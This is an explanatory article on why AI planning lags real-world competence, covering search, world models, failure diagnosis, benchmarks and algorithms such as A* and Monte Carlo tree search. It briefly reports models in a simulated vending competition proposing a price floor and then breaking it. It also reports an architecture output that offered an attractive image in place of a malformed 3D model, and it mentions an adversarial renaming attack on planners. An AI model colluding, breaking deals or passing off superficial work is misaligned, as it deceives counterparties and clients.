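# Why AI planning falls short of real-world competence: search algorithms, world models and the size of the action space

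## What a planning system consists of

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing actions by working out their consequences before acting. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (2025), a set of lecture slides by the computer scientist Dana Nau, traces the field and much of its current notation to automated theorem proving, the attempt to make computers find logical proofs. Planning programs have since become superhuman at board games such as chess and Go. Their plans fail more often in open-ended work and physical tasks, and it is not obvious which part of the system causes the failures.

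According to *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Nau, 2025), planning "relies on prediction + search". Search proposes actions to try, and prediction estimates what each would lead to. A planning system also needs a way to rank the predicted futures, which this formula omits. The *planner* is the algorithm that proposes action sequences, compares them and picks one.

### A van with three parcels

Suppose a van is in Ashby with three parcels beside it. Parcel 1 must go to Brook, parcel 2 to Corley and parcel 3 to Dunmore. Roads join the four towns in a ring, from Ashby to Brook to Corley to Dunmore and back to Ashby. This puzzle is a simplified version of the "logistics domain", a standard planning exercise with trucks and aeroplanes. The exercise appears in PDDL4J's *PDDL Tutorial*, a guide to the usual language for writing planning problems.

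A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, full enough to work out what each action would do. Four facts are enough here. At the start they are:

van = Ashby, parcel 1 = Ashby, parcel 2 = Ashby, parcel 3 = Ashby

The description deliberately leaves out fuel, traffic and the weight of the parcels because, as Nau puts it, a description needs only the objects that matter at the current level of abstraction. The van can be in four places and each of the three parcels in five (one of the four towns, or the van), so the puzzle has 4 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 500 possible states.

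An *action* has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which hold afterwards. Loading a parcel requires the parcel and the van to be in the same town. Unloading requires the parcel to be in the van, and driving requires a road between the two towns. In the starting state this leaves five legal actions: loading parcel 1, 2 or 3, and driving to Brook or Dunmore. Driving straight to Corley is illegal because no road connects it directly to Ashby. The system's *action space* is the set of all actions open to it at one step.

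Loading parcel 1 changes one fact, to "parcel 1 = van", and leaves the other three unchanged. Textbooks write this as γ(s, a) = s′, where the function γ takes a state s and an action a and gives the next state s′. If a is illegal in s, γ(s, a) is undefined.

A *plan* is a sequence of actions. It solves the problem if each action is legal when its turn comes and the final state meets the *goal*, which here means every parcel in its own town. Nine actions are enough:

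load 1, load 2, load 3, drive to Brook, unload 1, drive to Corley, unload 2, drive to Dunmore, unload 3

Nobody needs a computer for this. But consider a program that knows nothing about deliveries and looks for the plan by trying sequences. At any step it has at most five choices, since two roads lead out of every town and each parcel adds one option at most (load it if it is here, unload it if it is in the van, nothing if it is elsewhere). With b choices at each of d steps, the number of sequences is b multiplied by itself d times, or b^d. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (2026), start from the same count, because it binds people as much as machines. For b = 5:

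| Steps (d) | Sequences (5^d) | Time at a million sequences a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 0.003 seconds |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | about 10 seconds |
| 20 | 95,367,431,640,625 | about 3 years |

The number of choices considered at each step, b, is the *branching factor*. The van has up to 1,953,125 nine-step sequences, of which only twelve deliver everything (six orders of loading, each with two ways round the ring). Every extra step multiplies the number of sequences by five. Real search methods avoid most of this work, for example by treating sequences that reach the same one of the 500 states as equivalent.

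### Scores, horizons and shortcuts

A goal is a yes-or-no test that many plans can pass, including one in which the van circles the ring six times first. To rank these plans, a planner needs a score for each. The score often comes from *reward*, a number the system receives at each step, such as 10 for delivering a parcel and −1 for each drive. It can also come from the time or money a plan takes. The score a planner uses to rank the futures it predicts is called the *planning objective*.

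The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead that a planner considers, or that a task requires. When the two differ, the planner can choose a poor plan. For example, suppose a planner has a horizon of three and its objective is the number of parcels delivered by the end of those three steps. Its best plan is to load one parcel, drive to the next town and unload it. If the van does this with parcel 1, it ends up in Brook while two parcels are still in Ashby, and the whole job takes ten actions instead of nine. The plan was optimal for the planner's objective, but the planner didn't account for the drive back because it came after the third step.

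The standard fix is a *value function*, which estimates how good a state is in the long run. The planner can then stop at its horizon and use the value function to estimate everything after it. For the van, a suitable value is the number of actions still needed. This is seven after the hasty delivery to Brook and six after three steps spent loading all the parcels, so a three-step planner that uses these values loads first. A program can compute the values exactly for a puzzle of 500 states, but in chess it has to estimate them, and any errors in the estimates carry over into the plan.

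A system can also act without looking ahead by following a *policy*. This is a rule, often a neural network, that gives an action for each state with no search. For example, the van's policy could be to unload any parcel that belongs in the current town, load any parcel bound for another town, and otherwise drive to the next town round the ring. This works perfectly from the starting state. But if a flood closes the road from Brook to Corley, a van following this policy gets stuck at Brook, whereas a planner whose model includes the flood finds the way back through Ashby.

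The two are often combined, with a policy used to suggest which actions to consider. Some definitions link them more closely. Course slides from McGill University (2026), for example, define planning as any computation that starts from a model and produces or improves a policy, which would include practice in imagination long before a decision is needed. For the van, what matters is the narrower sense of looking ahead to choose what to do.

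### Prediction and the planning loop

For the van, a person wrote the function γ. People also write the rules of a *simulator*, a program that computes what follows from an action. A simulator can be exact for a board game but is an approximation for the physical and social world. A *world model* also computes what follows from an action, but a machine-learning system learns it from recorded experience.

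Terms vary across the literature. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) uses "simulator" for the role of predicting the next state, whether people wrote the predictor or a machine learned it. It defines a world model as a compression of how the physical world changes from state to state, built with limited computing resources. Because the model is a compression, it leaves out some details, and those details may matter for some decision.

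Nau notes that rules written by people are expensive to write and debug, sensitive to the original assumptions, and poorly suited to new environments. The van's rules are of the "classical" kind, which assumes a static world with one actor, no chance events and nothing hidden from view. *Deterministic State-Transition Systems* (Ghallab, Nau and colleagues, 2025) recommends such models because they are relatively easy to build and use. Most real environments violate these assumptions, which Nau considers tolerable as long as the resulting errors are rare and mild.

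Because predictions go wrong, a sensible system replans as it acts instead of following one plan to the end. It proposes some actions, predicts their results, scores the results, performs an action, observes what happened, and plans again from there.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot arm that works this way. Its goal is a photograph of the scene as it should look afterwards. Each action is a list of seven real numbers, three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for the gripper. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences of a fixed length. For each one, a world model predicts the resulting state step after step (an imagined run of this sort is a *rollout*), in the form of a numerical summary of the camera image. The planning objective is the distance between the last predicted summary and the summary of the goal photograph:

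score = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T) − z_goal‖

where P is the world model's prediction after T actions from the current state, z_goal is the summary of the photograph, and smaller is better. The planner keeps the sequences with the smallest distances, draws new ones near them and repeats this several times. Then the arm performs only the first action of the winning sequence. The camera takes a new image, and the process starts over.

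The same loop lets the van finish its deliveries despite the flood. The van reaches Brook and unloads parcel 1, and the driver sees the water. The planner then makes a new plan from the current state, with the Corley road removed, and routes the van through Ashby and Dunmore. The job takes ten actions in all. If the system had followed its original plan, it would have stopped at the sixth action.

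Planning afresh at every step takes time, and Nau warns that the world may change while the planner is still computing. A lazy variant keeps the old plan until a quick check predicts that it will fail. This saves work but misses better plans that have become available in the meantime.

### Go, a robot arm and a small business

The difficulty of each part of the loop depends heavily on the setting. In Go, a player places a stone on one of at most 361 points or passes. The rules are short and exact, and a program can list every legal move and compute its effect without error. The rules also determine the final score. The search is still difficult, and so is judging positions far from the end of the game.

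A planner for a robot arm can't list every possible move, because each move is a set of seven real numbers with infinitely many possible values, so it can only sample them. Its model of the physics is also approximate. The world model in *V-JEPA 2* learned how the arm behaves from about 62 hours of video, and it has to predict what the gripper will do to objects in rooms it has never seen. The score measures how closely a predicted scene resembles a photograph of the goal, which usually goes along with success at the task but is not the same thing.

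Now suppose the van belongs to a courier firm with four employees, and the owner wants a better year. She could raise prices, lease a second van, drop Corley from the route, ring an angry customer or hire a rival's driver. Nobody has written down a list of her options or the rules by which customers and rivals respond. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* discusses small organisations as a "substantially more speculative" extension of the idea, and only where the participants, the rules of interaction, the possible interventions and the time span are clearly defined. The owner would have to do much of the hard work herself to supply those definitions. Even then, some of what matters most, such as people's incentives and beliefs, would stay hidden from the model.

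### Where a failed plan went wrong

Suppose parcel 2 reaches Corley at four in the afternoon, but the customer needed it by noon. The search may have been poor, and the planner ran out of time before trying a faster legal sequence of actions. The prediction may have been wrong, with the model allowing twenty minutes for a road that took two hours. The score may have been misleading. If the planner minimised the distance driven, it may have found the shortest route, but the objective didn't include the noon deadline. Or the action space may have lacked the right action. A neighbour in Ashby was driving to Corley that morning and would have taken the parcel, but the action space contains only loading, unloading and driving, so more search could not have found that option.

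How to fix a failed plan depends on which part of the system caused the failure. More computing time helps if the search missed a good plan, but it can make matters worse if the model is inaccurate, since a longer search has more chances to find a plan that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. The visible result, such as a late parcel, is the same in each case, and the planner keeps no record of the cause.

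Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, propose a test for cases where someone already knows a plan that works. Give the known plan to the planner's own model and objective, and compare its cost with the costs of the candidates that the planner tried. If

cost(known plan) < lowest cost among the candidates

then the planner would have preferred the known plan to anything it tried, had it come across it, and the fault is a *search failure*. If a tried candidate has an equal or lower cost, the system has ranked a bad plan at least level with a good one, which is a *scoring failure*. The second verdict still leaves two suspects, because the planner computes its costs on predicted outcomes. Jia and colleagues separate them by applying the same cost to what really happens when a plan runs. If the cost ranks real outcomes well and predicted ones badly, the prediction is at fault.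 The test has a blind spot for the neighbour, though: it can only assess a plan that someone thought to write down in the planner's own vocabulary of actions.

Another approach is to replace one part with a perfect version and see whether the failures go away. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) did this for prediction by giving the planner the true environment in place of its learned model, a condition known as *oracle dynamics*. The planner still failed on some tasks, mostly because none of the action sequences it tried would have succeeded.

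Measuring a model's accuracy is also not enough to show how well it supports planning. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* that the largest part of a model's prediction error may not be the part whose correction most improves the choice of action. If the van's model overestimates the time for every route by half an hour, the van still takes the fastest one. But it may go the wrong way round the ring road if the model is off by ten minutes on a single road and right about all the others.

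## How well AI systems plan now, from formal puzzles to real work

A formal puzzle like the one with the van specifies everything except the plan. Other tasks specify less. A game may come without its rules, and a freelance commission may consist of a short brief and a folder of files, with no list of possible actions. AI systems generally do worst where people have specified least in advance, but there are exceptions, and most tests of open-ended work measure a good deal besides planning.

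Most recent results come from *large language models*, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Such a model can write a plan as it would write any other text. Cao, Men and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Planning*, express this as

π = arg max p(a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ | s₀)

which means: of all action sequences, pick the one that the model rates most probable given the starting state s₀. A single network proposes the actions, predicts their effects and ranks the results, so nobody can simply take out its world model and put a perfect one in its place.

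### Formal puzzles

Until recently, the evidence suggested that language models couldn't plan. *PlanBench*, a test set that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, tested models on small planning puzzles such as Blocksworld, where an arm moves blocks one at a time to build given stacks. Models of the time often wrote plans that didn't work. Success fell to near zero when researchers renamed the actions but left the puzzle unchanged, as Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*. This drop suggested that the models had been recalling familiar examples.

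This finding no longer holds for the best models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) set them a much harder test. The Blocksworld puzzles in PlanBench had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 moves, whereas the new ones had up to 477 blocks and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. The test used 45 newly generated tasks for each of eight kinds of puzzle from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. The models were unlikely to have seen solutions to these 360 tasks in training.

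Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. Its prompt contained the formal description of the puzzle, two worked examples from other puzzles and a checklist of common mistakes. A separate program checked every plan against the rules and accepted any valid plan of any length.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. The best specialised planning program, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with half an hour per task. Two other programs, DecStar and LAMA, solved 227 and 204. OpenAI's models improved quickly, from none solved by GPT-3.5 to 20 by GPT-4.1 and 205 by GPT-5.

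| Puzzle (45 tasks each) | What the plan must achieve | Best of the three planners | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches around allergies | 31 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 |
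| Rovers | Collect samples and send data from a planet | 34 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 30 | 34 |

A lead of eleven tasks is small when each task was attempted once. The planners' column totals 253, so someone who knew which of the three programs suited each puzzle would still have beaten the model.

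Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on Childsnack and Spanner, where a plan repeats a short pattern many times, but on Rovers it solved fewer than half as many tasks as LAMA. In Blocksworld, the Gemini models' printed reasoning often followed a well-known recipe of putting every block on the table, then building the required stacks from scratch. This recipe always works but wastes moves, and it involves no comparison of alternatives, so it is closer to the van's fixed policy than to search. Because the test accepted any valid plan, a model could use a good recipe instead of looking ahead. The results therefore show that the best models can write very long plans without an illegal step, but not how much they search. Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage when a task demands the shortest possible plan.

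### Scrambled names

To find out how much the models relied on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the puzzles with a random string, which makes no difference to a planning program. The number of tasks solved fell from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 205 to 152 for GPT-5, from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1, and from 20 to 0 for GPT-4.1.

Random names don't rule out recall, because a model may recognise a puzzle by its structure. In its printed reasoning, Gemini often identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four. Scrambling the names lost it seven tasks in each group, whereas it should have lost more in the unrecognised group if recognition explained most of its success. Memory of these particular puzzles therefore can't account for the score, though practice on similar ones during training may well have helped.

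The names used in a planning puzzle can still cause a model to fail. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) describes a renaming method that sharply reduced the success of several *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length in text before they answer. On one kind of puzzle, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 60% of tasks with disguised names, and 98% when a prompt asked it to translate the names back into ordinary words. The actions and their effects were the same throughout, so most of those failures came from the description, and a better search method would not have addressed their cause.

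The models also need far more computing resources than classical planners. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the planners run on a single processor core and typically finish in seconds. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-card memory, and the models use orders of magnitude more energy. A classical planner is usually the better choice for anyone who already has a formal description of their problem.

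### Why two other studies found worse planning

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., October 2026) seems to contradict all this. It tested four models on 50 tasks written in plain English and checked every action against a hidden formal version of the task. Forty tasks had a solution, and the shortest solutions took between 2 and 63 actions. The best combination of model and prompt, GPT-4o told to reason step by step, solved 31 of the 40. The weaker models did far worse, and GPT-4o-mini never solved more than 27.5%.

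Most failures involved an illegal action, equivalent to unloading a parcel that isn't in the van. Depending on the prompt, 46% to 64% of plans contained one, while only 2.5% to 9% used legal actions throughout but missed the goal. At least on the surface, the models mostly failed by mispredicting the state their actions would produce.

In what Cao and colleagues call *closed-loop* planning, a system can look at the world between actions, whereas in *open-loop* planning it fixes the whole sequence at the start. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues let the same models act one step at a time, with a tool that reported the current state on request. The best score fell to 40%, though one might expect the extra information to help. The environment was no harder than before, since an agent could have written the full plan first and then carried it out. But the agents asked for the current state before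 only 7.3% of their actions, and a single illegal action ended the run. The researchers acknowledge that a more forgiving rule would have helped.

The other ten tasks had no solution. Classical methods can prove that no plan exists, but the language models identified the tasks as unsolvable in only 32 of 360 runs, or about 9%. When the models acted one step at a time, about nine in ten of the runs that missed this ended with an illegal action. A test with only solvable tasks would not reveal this weakness.

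Göbel and colleagues came closer to separating prediction from choice. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, 102 Blocksworld tasks with three minutes for each. In one condition, the model wrote a complete plan and started over if the plan failed. In the other, it acted inside a simulator that returned the exact new state after each action and could list the legal moves. The model solved 65 tasks alone and 68 with the simulator, but with the simulator it used nearly six times as much text per solved task. An ordinary planner solved 87.

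The simulator condition resembles oracle dynamics, because the model no longer has to work out what its actions do. If faulty prediction had been the main obstacle, exact states should have raised the score by much more than three tasks. The comparison isn't perfect, since each condition ran only once per task and every exchange with the simulator used up some of the three-minute limit. Göbel and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that the simulator confirmed an action was legal but didn't show whether it brought the goal closer. In planning terms, the simulator runs lacked a good value function. Six of them stopped early because the model wrongly or prematurely concluded that the task was impossible, though it had solved four of those same tasks without the simulator.

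The three studies differ in almost everything that matters:

| Study | Models | What the model receives | Tasks | Best language-model result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrêa and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and others | Formal description, two examples, checklist | 360 large puzzles | 245 (68%) |
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each | Plain-English description, no examples | 40 solvable puzzles | 31 (78%) |
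| Göbel and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Formal description, with or without a simulator, three minutes | 102 Blocksworld puzzles | 68 (67%) |

The percentages aren't comparable, because the first set of puzzles is much harder. The choice of models probably explains most of the conflict. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues picked models without special training in reasoning, because they were testing prompting methods that other researchers had designed for such models. The nearest equivalent in the larger study, GPT-4.1, solved only 20 of 360 tasks, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Corrêa and colleagues also credit reasoning training for the leap to GPT-5.

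The prompts may explain some of the rest. The checklist in the larger study included a reminder that every action must be legal in the state where it occurs, which is the rule the older models broke. None of the three studies tested the same model with both kinds of prompt, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Games without instructions

Even the plain-English tasks included descriptions of what each action did. *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of simple turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, has no such descriptions. A player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things, and then plan with what it has learned.

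When the Foundation released the games in March 2026, people could solve all of them and the best AI model scored 0.5%. In July the Foundation reported 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In September it published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model and sends its actions back. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context (the text it can take into account at one time).

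The standard harness gives the fairer comparison between companies, but the gap between the two scores is also useful. The model and the games stayed the same, so some 37 points depended on how the software handled the record of earlier moves and discoveries. Someone who saw only the lower score might have blamed the model's planning or its understanding of the rules, when much of the problem was the information available to it.

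A near-perfect score shows that a system can work out the rules of a small, closed game and plan well enough to win. A low score is much harder to interpret, because a system that misunderstands the goal will fail however well it plans.

### Hours of computer work

Ordinary computer work is less tidy than formal puzzles. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running chart from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-4, from 2023, managed tasks of three and a half minutes, and GPT-5, from August 2025, managed about three and a half hours. In spring 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too easy to measure stronger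 models.

The figures also depend on which tasks are included. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and new test software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

METR's *time horizon* differs from a planner's horizon, which is the number of steps it looks ahead. A person may need a whole day to repair a large program, but the work can consist of repeatedly running the tests and fixing whatever failed. A system could do this without ever looking more than a few steps ahead. A system may also plan well but still fail at long tasks because a small chance of error at each step adds up.

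Tests of desktop work have a similar problem. Many, such as *OSWorld*, have a model operate a real computer environment and use a script to check the outcome. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that failures in these tests may come from misread screens, a fragile interface or missing knowledge as much as from planning. Even a success doesn't show that every step was acceptable.

### Freelance commissions and office work

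The lowest headline scores come from complete professional projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* consists of 240 projects from experienced freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of them took the original freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An AI system receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's.

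When the benchmark was released, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The rise reflects both better models and the stronger supporting software used in the newer runs, which included a second agent that criticised each draft and sent it back for revision.

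In the published examples, the failures often seem to come from something other than bad planning. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was the best of the AI versions, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture should have shown was malformed. The crude prongs reflect poor skill at a single step. The bathroom is closer to a fault in the objective, since the picture would score well with anyone who didn't open the 3D file.

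AI systems also have trouble judging the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models' work. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that people accepted. A planner that used such a judge as its objective would often stop at work that a client would reject.

The models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a project took people increased. If long chains of decisions were the main difficulty, the models should have failed more often on the longer projects. They still cannot transcribe music, which a trained person does quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding work that would take a person hours. These results also count against planning depth as the chief obstacle, though the evidence is weak because human hours only roughly track the number of decisions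 that depend on one another.

Newer models have done better on office work, though it was scored differently. Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models regular tasks from their own research institute, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%, meaning they met about two-thirds of the grading criteria. In the freelance test, by contrast, work passes only if the whole piece is good enough. The two results are compatible because a report that meets most criteria can still be unusable.

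These tests also mostly leave out the planning needed to define a job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the tasks in the freelance index and two similar tests as well-defined and relatively self-contained. Somebody has already decided that the job is worth doing, where it ends and which files matter. The courier firm's owner has to decide all of this before she can begin. The index also excludes projects that need direct contact with the client.

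### Running a shop for a year

Epoch AI's page *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs that matches her problem more closely. An AI agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices, bargaining with suppliers and paying daily fees. Some suppliers are dishonest, some deliveries never arrive and some customers ask for refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

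This design is useful because early decisions have consequences months later. A cheap order in March can leave the machine full of unsaleable stock in June. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, and Epoch AI notes that even the top models earn only a small fraction of that. However, Andon Labs calculated the human figure rather than measuring it by having a person run the simulated business.

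Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version in which three models ran competing machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This isn't comparable with the $63,000, because the rivals were competing for trade on the same street. In either version, the final balance depends on planning, forecasting, bargaining and memory over millions of words of text, so a poor result can't be traced to any one of them from the balance alone.

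Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real machines, and had installed seven in company offices by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and people restocked the shelves for a fee. Customers could send an agent special requests, which expanded the action space to include buying nearly anything for sale.

Anthropic and Andon Labs ran trials of this kind under the name Project Vend. In one, an agent ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices while a second agent acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and was ruined after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Claude Opus 4.6 later did much better in the simulated business, but both the model and the setting had changed, so the result doesn't show that Opus 4.6 would have kept the real kiosk solvent.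 The kiosk's collapse also doesn't seem to be due to too little lookahead, since a rough estimate of what a vending business could earn from a live fish would have been enough to reject that purchase.

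## How search algorithms plan and why their cost grows so fast

The vending business tests too many abilities at once to show what search can do on its own. We can isolate search by assuming that the planner has a perfect model, as it does for the van and its three parcels. The planner then makes no prediction errors, but it still has to find a good sequence of actions among a vast number of bad ones.

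A 20-step plan with ten choices at each step has 10^20 possible sequences. A computer that checked a million of them a second would need about three million years to check them all. Practical planners skip nearly all of these sequences, and search algorithms differ mainly in how they select which ones to skip.

### A* and satisficing planners

The standard method for finding a shortest plan is A* (pronounced "A star"), which dates from 1968. It keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet explored, and gives each one a score:

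f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the number of actions taken to reach state s, and h(s) is a *heuristic*, an estimate of how many more are needed to reach the goal. A* repeatedly removes the state with the lowest score from the list, applies every legal action to it and adds the resulting states to the list. It stops when the state it removes meets the goal. If h never overestimates, the plan it returns is a shortest one, because every state still on the list would lead to a plan at least as long.

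For the van, a suitable h is the number of loadings and unloadings still to do, plus the number of other towns the van still has to enter. At the start this gives 6 + 3 = 9. The five legal first actions then score as follows:

| First action | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load any parcel | 1 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 9 |
| Drive to Brook or Dunmore with no parcels | 1 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 10 |

The empty drive doesn't reduce h, because the van now has to return to Ashby. A* never explores the resulting state, since every state along the nine-action plan has a score of 9. Only 18 non-goal states have that score, so A* explores at most 18 of the puzzle's 500 states.

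Planning programs can work out heuristics by solving a much easier version of the puzzle. A common method is to let actions add facts but never remove them. When the van drives from Ashby to Brook in this relaxed version, it counts as being in both towns. The length of the relaxed solution serves as h. This estimate is poor when a plan uses something up. If the van had a small fuel tank, the relaxed solution would not account for running out of fuel, because driving would never use any.

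*Satisficing planners* accept any valid plan, even if a shorter one exists. Some rank states by h alone and ignore how many actions it took to reach them. Others multiply h by a weight greater than 1, which steers the search more directly towards states that look close to the goal. With a weight of 2 and an h that never overestimates, the plan is at most twice as long as the shortest. LAMA, one of the programs that Corrêa and colleagues compared with language models, first searches greedily for any plan and then uses the remaining time to look for shorter ones.

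The benefit of a heuristic can be expressed as an *effective branching factor*. This is the number of choices per step at which an unguided search would do as much work as the guided one. The table assumes a million sequences a second:

| Effective branching factor | 20 steps | Time | 40 steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^20 | 3 million years | 10^40 | 3 × 10^26 years |
| 3 | 3.5 billion | 58 minutes | 1.2 × 10^19 | 385,000 years |
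| 2 | 1 million | 1 second | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 1.5 | about 3,300 | 0.003 seconds | 11 million | 11 seconds |

A heuristic that cuts the branching factor from 10 to 1.5 makes an infeasible 20-step problem trivial. But search time still grows exponentially with the number of steps, and even at 1.5, an 80-step plan would take nearly four years to find.

### Monte Carlo tree search

In chess, a planner also has to allow for an opponent's replies, and nobody has found a quick estimate of a position's strength that is always reliable. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), chess has about 10^47 possible positions and shogi, or Japanese chess, about 10^71. *Monte Carlo tree search* limits the search by exploring promising moves deeply and others hardly at all.

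*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that used this method and learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of the final result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win (the value function).

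AlphaZero's search consists of many simulations. Each one starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree of positions explored so far until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates that position, the program adds it to the tree, and the estimate updates the average value of every move on the way there. To choose a move within a simulation, AlphaZero uses a rule called PUCT, which picks the move a with the highest

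Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that chose a in position s. P(s, a) is the network's probability for a. N(s) is the number of earlier choices made at s, N(s, a) is how many of them were a, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network favours or the search has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1 and a position has three legal moves, with 100 simulations so far:

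| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The network gave A a higher probability than B, and most simulations so far have tried A. But B has led to better positions on average, so the next simulation tries B. If B continues to do well, it will overtake A in visits. At the end of the search, AlphaZero can play the most visited move.

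In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program. Stockfish used *alpha-beta search*, which skips any line of play that is provably worse than one it has already found. With a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the other 72. The difference in computation was smaller than the position counts suggest, because AlphaZero's large neural network takes far more computation to evaluate a position than Stockfish's formula does. Still, the result shows that a planner with good guidance can play well while examining far fewer positions.

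Guidance can also keep the search from trying the best move. If the network gives a winning move a probability of 0.001, the move's bonus is only 0.1 after 10,000 simulations in which the search never tried it. If other moves have higher totals, the search may run out of time before it tries the winning move.

### Sampling and gradients for continuous actions

When actions are continuous, a planner has to sample them. The robot-arm planner in *V-JEPA 2* did this with the *cross-entropy method*, which draws action sequences from a probability distribution, usually a bell curve with a mean and a spread for each number in the sequence. After scoring each batch, the planner fits a new distribution to the few best sequences and draws the next batch from it.

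Suppose the only action is a push along a line, and the best distance is 9 centimetres. The first curve has a mean of 0 and a spread of 10, and the planner draws pushes of −14, −6, −1, 3, 8 and 15. The three closest to 9 are 3, 8 and 15, which have a mean of 8.7 and a spread of 4.9. The planner draws the next batch from a curve with that mean and spread, so most of those pushes land much nearer to 9.

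The arm performs one action and then plans again, a loop that engineers call *model predictive control*. The horizon moves forward with each action, but the planner can still miss a mistake whose consequences lie beyond the horizon.

Sampling works badly for long sequences. If one action in ten is good enough at each step, only one random 20-step sequence in 10^20 succeeds. Refitting helps only if some sequences in the first batch score better than others and are also closer to a solution.

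When the model is a neural network, the planner can also use *gradients*, which show how a small change in each action would change the final score. It can then adjust the whole sequence to improve the score, instead of guessing. This becomes unstable over a long horizon, because the effect of an early action passes through every later step. Over 50 steps, that effect grows about 9,000-fold if each step multiplies it by 1.2, and almost disappears if each step multiplies it by 0.8. The planner can also get stuck when the only successful route begins by moving away from the goal, for example to get round an obstacle.

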